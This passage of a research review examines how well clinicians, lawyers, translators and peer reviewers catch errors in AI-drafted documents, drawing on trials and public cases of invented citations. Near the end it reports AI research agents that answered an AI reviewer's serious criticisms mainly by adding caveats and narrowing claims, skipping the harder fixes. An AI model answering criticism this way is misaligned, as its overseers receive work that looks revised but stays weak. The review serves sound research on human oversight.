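Clinicians also remove some errors by choosing which drafts to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker on real drafts and found 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians used, compared with 0.69 among the rest. But subtle errors of clinical reasoning, such as failing to send a patient for urgent care or to explain what to do if symptoms got worse, made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used. Clinicians may be good at rejecting obviously bad drafts while letting through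 some that overlook the same kind of emergency as Biro's global errors.

### Clinical notes and radiology reports

Language models also write up consultations and summarise medical records, and their errors include omissions. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, describes omissions as particularly hard to find because the reader has to notice what is absent. An omission is usually a global fault, since the reader can detect it only by comparing the text with the conversation or the patient's needs.

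*CARE* (2026) describes a small trial of a system that flags possible omissions and invented content in medical summaries. Three clinicians, all co-authors, read source documents and AI summaries, highlighted important sentences missing from the summaries, and edited the summaries. Their recall was 50.4 per cent with the source available and apparently without the system's flags, which Fox and colleagues call an optimistic upper bound on what clinicians find.

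The flags alone covered 56.7 per cent of the true omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3 per cent, for a total of about 79 per cent. All three clinicians highlighted more omissions themselves when they had the flags, whereas reviewers in OpenAI's experiment with criticisms of summaries seemed to write fewer of their own criticisms when they had help. Even with the system's help, the clinicians removed or rewrote only 56 per cent of the invented sentences. Because there were only three clinicians, all of whom had helped to develop the system, the percentages could change a good deal in a larger trial.

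Fox and colleagues studied whether language models can do this checking instead. Fox works at Composo, a company that deploys such checkers. The researchers took sound clinical notes and made versions with a single error by removing, adding or altering a fact. They then measured how often a model scored the flawed version below the sound one, counting ties as half, so random guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when a fact had been added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when one had been removed.

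The models did better when they first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The version that detected the most caught 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the sound ones. A clinician could follow the same routine, checking for specific facts instead of asking generally whether anything is missing. But Fox and colleagues tested it only on models, and a long list of facts might tire a human reader.

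They also audited three commercial note-writing products in a companion study, and two of them described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. A sentence saying that the patient's abdomen was soft is ordinary in a clinical note, so a reviewer who checks each finding for medical plausibility could approve every one. To doubt such a sentence, the reviewer has to remember that the doctor and patient were on the phone.

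Radiologists in *RadMatch* (2026) found a much larger share of errors than Biro's doctors did. The researchers inserted errors into radiology reports, and four radiologists read the reports without knowing how many errors there were or where. Two radiologists read each report. They logged an average of 2.7 errors in reports with three or four inserted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. If every error they logged was an inserted one, they found between 60 and 90 per cent. They raised few false alarms, logging only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no inserted errors.

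Most of the errors the radiologists logged were factual, with invented findings making up 57 per cent of the total and omissions 9 per cent. The readers, reports and errors differed from Biro's, so we can't attribute the better result to a single cause. One likely reason is that the radiologists' only task was to log errors, whereas the doctors were answering messages and had to notice for themselves that a draft needed more than light editing.

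The researchers had meant every insertion to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71 per cent of the invented findings insignificant. The radiologists might have left some of these in if they had been preparing the reports for patients' records.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured noticing errors separately from correcting them by asking experts to check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and disagreed with 10 per cent of the correct outputs. They caught 51 per cent of the errors in which the AI had reported something that wasn't there, and 40 per cent of those in which it had missed something. They seldom changed their own ratings afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. Unlike leaving an error in a draft, this isn't necessarily a failure, because an expert who rated a lesson correctly has no reason to change that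 rating after seeing that the AI is mistaken.

### Business recommendations and legal memos

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an influential early trial by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One part of the experiment used a task chosen because the AI would get it wrong. Consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands its chief executive should invest in. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how to read it.

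Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. Graders nevertheless rated the GPT-4 users' written recommendations more highly, even when the answer was wrong. The fault was global, because a reader could find it only by comparing the recommendation with two sources. But the graders judged the writing and reasoning separately from the answer, so their ratings do not prove that good prose deceived them. A chief executive who received only the recommendation would have been less able than the graders to find the error, with neither the interviews nor the correct answer to check it against.

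GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might solve this case. Later work suggests that the effect of AI help depends on the quality of the person's own draft. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a 2026 trial in which about 100 law students did several legal writing tasks on the same problem. In the last task, they all used AI to revise a memo they had written without it. Weaker memos often improved, but stronger ones sometimes got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a blog post by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper, adds that the students had 20 minutes and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

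Part of this pattern could be chance. If a memo gets a high mark because a grader happened to like it, a second version is likely to score lower, whoever revises it. Likewise, a memo with an unluckily low mark is likely to score higher the second time. Every student had AI for the final task, so there was no group revising without it to show how much of the change was due to chance. The trial also contained no planted errors, so it can't show which faults the students accepted from the model and which they introduced themselves.

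Other results from the same trial were more favourable to AI. Students who used it at the start, to summarise a legal rule from five sources, did that task 50 to 70 per cent better than those who did not. They also did better on the next memo, when nobody had AI. In a different trial, described by AI World, law students using OpenAI's o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also introduced invented content. Work done without AI also contained some invented content, and work done with a tool that drew on legal sources contained about as much.

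Lawyers say some errors are much harder to find than others. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders, who represent people unable to pay for a lawyer, worried more about misleading summaries than about obvious citation errors. One described answers that cited a real case for a principle the case did not support. A lawyer can catch a nonexistent case by searching a legal database, but has to read the judgment to find out that a draft has misstated a real one. Both are factual errors in a single sentence, but if the client's argument depends on the misstated case, the whole argument fails.

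Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors of several such kinds into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs to test AI checkers rather than lawyers. GPT-5, working through the excerpts in several steps, found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but its overall score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55 per cent. These figures imply that about six in ten of its flags were wrong, so a lawyer using it would still have to decide which ones to believe. All the models did poorly on the subtler errors.

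### Correcting machine translation

Translators have been correcting machine output for decades, which they call post-editing. It is a useful comparison because the translator can check the draft against the source text, the closest thing to a complete answer key for meaning. The job changed around 2016, when neural systems began to replace statistical ones. The statistical systems often produced visibly broken sentences, while neural systems usually write smooth sentences even when they get the meaning wrong.

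Suppose the source says "Do not take these tablets with milk" and the translation says "Take these tablets with milk". The translation is short, grammatical and plausible, so someone who reads it without the source has no reason to suspect an error, though comparing the two would reveal it at once. If the system had written "Milk with tablets not these take", even a reader who did not know the source language would have noticed a problem.

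In *The Impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by Student Translators* (2019), Masaru Yamada found that students corrected a smaller share of the errors in neural output than in output from an older statistical system. Yamada suggested that the neural system's errors were harder for students to spot because they were more like those a person makes.

This fits the idea that fluency hides errors, but it could also be that the better system no longer makes the easy errors. The ones left would then be harder on average, and students would correct a smaller share of them even if smooth prose had no effect. Comparing two systems can't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would need to put the same error of meaning into a smooth sentence and a clumsy one.

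In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations of Chinese news articles. The translators preferred the human versions more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read isolated sentences. If a machine translates a company's name differently in the first and fourth paragraphs, both sentences may be good on their own, but someone reading the whole document will think they refer to different companies.

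These translators were stating preferences, not post-editing, so the results don't show how many errors they would have corrected. Still, a professional who works through a translation one sentence at a time, as translation software encourages, seems likely to leave in errors of this kind. A student who compares each sentence with the source may catch the missing "not" but overlook the second company.

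### Why smooth prose might hide faults

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people might check fluent prose less well. One is that readers mistake ease of reading for understanding, so they feel they have followed an argument even when the paragraph doesn't contain one. The other is that fluent prose lacks the misspellings and clumsy sentences that make readers slow down and reread, and while rereading they may find more serious problems.

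In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited abstracts of scientific papers without knowing who or what had written them. They changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts, mostly because those were easier to read. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found that people writing audio descriptions for video made fewer deletions and major rewrites when the AI drafts were better, but could miss subtle inaccuracies. Good drafts also need less editing, and the abstracts contained no planted errors, so we cannot tell whether the researchers missed problems because the text read smoothly or were right to change less.

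*For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. A wrongly transcribed word often makes a sentence nonsensical, so the reader can see where to look. The contrast with Biro's trial is rough, because the documents and errors were different, and some wrongly transcribed words do fit their sentences.

If difficulty makes people think harder, making a text physically harder to read should also help. Adam Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that people made fewer careless mistakes on trick questions printed in a hard-to-read font. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

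Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined the original experiment with 16 later ones, involving more than 7,000 people in total, and found no benefit from the harder-to-read font (*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, 2015). The large replication project Many Labs 2 (2018) also failed to reproduce a related result on logic problems from Alter's paper. An employer should therefore not expect reviewers to find more errors in AI drafts if the drafts are printed in pale grey italics.

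These failures are evidence against the general claim that any difficulty produces careful thought. They are weaker evidence against the lost-cue explanation, because a hard-to-read font affects the whole text and gives the reader no information about the author, whereas a misspelling occurs in one place and suggests that the author was careless. A reader who sees "recieve" in the clinic memo, for example, might wonder whether the manager had checked the figures.

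Reviewers can also miss AI errors when there is no smooth writing to hide them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. An AI system suggested a single category on that scale for each mammogram, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong.

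Advice written by people can also mislead. The same source describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, though some of it was labeled as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. People seem to be influenced by a ready-made answer, and fluent prose may add to that influence or merely accompany it. Biro's point about reliability could also explain much of what looks like an effect of fluency, because a system that writes well is often right.

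A direct test of the lost-cue explanation would keep the errors the same and vary only the prose. The passages in *Who Thinks First?* (2026) would be suitable. Each participant judged eight AI-written passages of 150 words, four sound and four flawed, with the sources at hand. Some of the flawed passages misreported the evidence (a factual error), and others drew a conclusion that the evidence did not support (a global error). Researchers could add a few spelling mistakes to half of the passages, placing them beside the faults in the flawed ones. If people then found more of the unsupported conclusions without rejecting more of the sound passages, the lost-cue explanation would have good support.

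Software can also give readers a cue. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task and the accompanying draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to say what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. A control group did neither.

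Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, and it did not make the work feel more demanding. However, people thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so an employer who asked staff which to use would probably choose the less effective one. A question about assumptions might lead someone reviewing the clinic memo to check its comparison of the two months.

### Subject knowledge and skill in writing

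Dratsch's experiment gives the clearest evidence that subject expertise helps. Very experienced radiologists got 82.3 per cent of their ratings right when the AI was correct, about the same as inexperienced ones. When the AI was wrong, they got only 45.5 per cent right, but this was more than twice the inexperienced radiologists' share.

The evidence from prose is weaker. All of Biro's participants were practising doctors, so this trial, like the experiments with journal reviewers, had no novices for comparison. The Minnesota researchers sensibly recommend using AI where lawyers know enough to check its work, but their study could not test this advice because all the students were working on an unfamiliar subject.

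Researchers have studied writing skill even less in these trials. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* suggests that academic writing experience helps people recognise the peculiarities of AI prose. But recognising that AI wrote an abstract is a different skill from finding its errors. An editor who dislikes a familiar AI phrase may improve the sentence and leave its false claim in place.

A medical editor might catch the misspelled medicine more often than Biro's doctors did, but would probably not suspect ketoacidosis from a parent's description of a sick child. Researchers could test this by giving Biro's 18 drafts to doctors, medical editors, doctors who also edit, and people who are neither, then comparing how often each group catches each error. If doctors who also edit still sent the reply about the stomach bug, the cause would more likely be how they understood the job than a lack of knowledge.

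## Records of AI-written documents reviewed at work

At work, nobody has a list of planted errors to check a review against, and a missed fault usually becomes known only if someone else finds it later. The best-documented cases involve invented references, which courts and journalists often call "hallucinations".

### A consultancy report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The department published the final report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a law lecturer at the University of Sydney, noticed that many of its references looked wrong. According to DigiconAsia, up to 20 of them were fictitious.

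Letters released by the department, DEWR, include a list of errors that a journalist sent to the department in August 2025. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she never wrote, and cited one of them on five pages. She had written a book on the rule of law and blog posts with titles similar to the false ones, so the false titles would have looked plausible to anyone who knew her work slightly. The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to justify a principle of software design. According to the list, the article argues against placing excessive conditions on welfare.

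The misused article is the hardest of these factual errors to find because a reviewer has to read the article, just as a lawyer has to read a real judgment to see that a draft misstates it.

Deloitte told the government that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this probably contributed to the errors. Formatting sounds like clerical work, which may be why nobody checked whether the results were true. Deloitte (2025) later apologised and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", so the case is weak evidence about what a careful reviewer would have missed.

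Before it apologised, Deloitte had reviewed the whole report under its chief risk officer's direction. The firm corrected the references, revised its summary of the court case and edited the prose for clarity. It said the findings and recommendations were unaffected. Even so, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that a further corrected version replaced Deloitte's revised report in February 2026.

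The recommendations may well be sound, since Deloitte also examined the system's code and rules. But correcting the references doesn't test whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, which is a global question. An American court objected to a similar repair in a case described by the legal data company Vaquill (2026). The revised filing omitted the invented cases but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court said this was not a correction and called it a cover-up.

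### Invented citations in court

The first prominent case of this kind was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. The lawyers had relied on ChatGPT, and the court imposed a $5,000 penalty. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, lists ten invented cases in *Mata*. According to Vaquill, the database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide by 10 October 2026.

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check a filing, although the lawyer who signs it is responsible for doing so. In *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases in which opposing lawyers or the court had identified AI-related errors. About 90 per cent of the law firms involved had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. One possible reason is that a lawyer working alone has no colleague to read the draft, but small firms may also use AI differently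 or face more scrutiny. Large firms make these mistakes too. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised in April 2026 for a filing that repeatedly misquoted the US bankruptcy code, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*.

Charlotin separates invented material from false quotations and from real sources that a filing misrepresents. The 50 most recent decisions in a copy of the database from late May 2026 include 48 with the type of fault recorded:

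| Type of fault | Decisions that include it | Decisions with no other type |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case, rule or other material | 42 | 12 |
| Misrepresented case or rule | 28 | 1 |
| False quotation | 14 | 4 |

Misrepresentation is common in these decisions but almost never appears alone. Perhaps models that misstate cases usually invent some too, or perhaps courts notice misrepresentations mainly when an invented case has already made them suspicious. A lawyer who misstates a real case may also seem merely careless, so the decision may never mention AI.

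### An AI-written paper that passed peer review

In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested whether a paper written entirely by AI could pass peer review. They submitted three such papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as arranged.

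The paper tested whether discouraging sudden changes in a neural network's internal state would help it do arithmetic with unfamiliar combinations of numbers and operators, and reported that it did not. The reviewers wanted a better explanation of why the method should work, tests on other kinds of network, and tasks besides arithmetic. These are global objections, but a reviewer could ask for more networks and tasks in many small studies without comparing the paper's claims with its results.

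The makers examined the paper and its code themselves and listed more specific faults:

| Fault | Level | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper cites a textbook for the type of network, instead of the original 1997 article | Factual | Know the literature |
| A caption refers to accuracy, but the graph shows a measure of error | Factual | Compare the caption with the graph |
| The paper says the method acts on the network's "hidden states", but it acts on the input's representation | Factual | Read the code |
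| A graph contradicts a claim about which network did better | Global | Compare the claim with the graph |
| The training and test sums overlap by about 57 per cent | Global | Examine the data or code |

The overlap matters most, because a network can answer a sum it saw in training without generalising. Neither published review mentions the overlap, nor does the makers' summary of all three.

One reviewer repeated the mistaken description of the method when summarising the paper. The wording gave no sign of the mistake, just as the polished clinic memo gives no sign that Mrs Cole may be the wrong person. Another reviewer recommended acceptance but reported low confidence, a rating that meant they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

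People had also selected the accepted paper from the system's output. They chose three of the roughly 40 ideas it generated, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript. Yamada and colleagues wanted to know whether at least one paper could pass, and did not measure how often the system would succeed.

### Experts who rejected AI research

A more demanding review produced different objections. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, the central questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for NeurIPS, another leading conference.

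One question was whether researchers could measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal settings. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model's predictions from tables of data become less accurate. David Africa gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen gave the alarm paper 1 out of 6. Their main objections sort roughly as follows:

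| Level | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Terms change without explanation | Two notations for accuracy |
| Factual | None | A supposedly new test had largely or entirely appeared in earlier work |
| Global | No clear use for the method; apparently hand-picked traits; a possibly circular measure; little justification for small training sets; main findings hard to extract | A sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts; too little real-world data; conflicting descriptions of the test; important points buried in engineering detail |

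The circular measure is a fault that a reader cannot detect from any single sentence. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then judged success partly by counting words typical of that trait. If a model has been trained to use cheerful words, counting those words is weak evidence that its personality has changed.

Most of the objections are global, and neither expert complained of an invented reference. But the review form covered quality, clarity, significance and originality, which gave the experts a broad task definition. They had also spent months on the same questions, which helped them judge the work but may have made them favour their own approach. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his. Both men knew they were reading AI writing and found it hard to follow, so the experiment provides little evidence about reviewing fluent AI prose.

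The agents also had an AI reviewer, which identified many of the same problems. Like Nguyen, it observed that testing six measures could not prove that no measure would work. It never recommended accepting a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although both had spent less than half of their $3,000.

Here a diagnosis pointed to a repair, such as a better experiment, but the agents did something easier. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the AI review listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They also caution that the AI reviewer had no good paper to judge and may have rejected everything.

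### What people say about their own checking

Public cases and experiments cover only a small part of AI-assisted work, so researchers also ask people what they do. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI in office and professional work and collected 936 examples of that use. Participants described their critical thinking shifting towards checking information, fitting AI output into their work and overseeing the task. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

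This could mean that trust makes people careless, or that people trust AI on tasks where it usually does well and sensibly check less. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it didn't measure how many errors each person let through.

Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* describes a newer survey, from early 2026, by the Management Consultancies Association, a British trade body. It found that 76 per cent of member firms used AI for research and gathering information, and about two-thirds used it to produce written content. These figures suggest that consultants have many drafts to review, but they don't show how consultants review them.

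People can report that they opened a source or recalculated a percentage, but they cannot report a fault they never noticed. Someone who corrects "recieve" in the clinic memo and misses the false conclusion may honestly say that they checked the memo and found one error. People who overlook most of the faults in AI drafts may therefore conclude that the drafts are good. They also recall mistakes they caught more easily than drafts they approved without incident, so their memory is a poor sample of their work.

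More specific questions would make these records somewhat more informative. Someone who checked only the spelling could truthfully answer yes to "Did you check the draft?" but not to "Did you compare the conclusion with the figures?" Even a truthful yes to the second question wouldn't show whether the person made the comparison correctly.

### Why invented references become public

An invented reference is unusually easy to expose. People could check Rudge's complaint about the Crawford books without agreeing on welfare policy, because Crawford could confirm that she had not written them. If he had instead argued that a recommendation was weak, Deloitte could have disagreed, and a journalist would have had to weigh two expert opinions.

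Some organisations also look specifically for bad references. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported that 16 of the 27 citations in a report by the consultancy EY referred to sources that did not exist. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar investigation of four reports by PwC. Because these investigations check references, the problems they find are mostly faulty references, whatever the quality of the reports' arguments.

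In the PwC case, a reader could have spotted some signs without leaving the document. One report stated three times that human error causes 90 per cent of traffic accidents. Its footnotes cited one source the first time, none the second and two others the third. GPTZero's researcher said the claim itself was not false. Another footnote contained a web address ending in a tag that named ChatGPT. An editor who noticed either sign would have had reason to check the rest of the references.

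Weak arguments are harder to attribute to AI because people write them too. A citation to a nonexistent book makes readers suspect AI, but an unsupported recommendation may look like ordinary bad consulting. The public record can therefore badly distort how common each fault is. Suppose 100 reports contain invented references and 300 contain unsupported conclusions. If newspapers report 20 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second, readers will see 20 cases of invented references and three of unsupported conclusions.

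The same selection affects who seems to find the faults. In the public cases, the people credited are mostly academics, opposing lawyers, judges and outside investigators. But when a colleague removes an invented reference before publication, there is usually no public record. The public cases therefore cannot show how often internal reviewers find faults, or whether outsiders are generally better at finding them.
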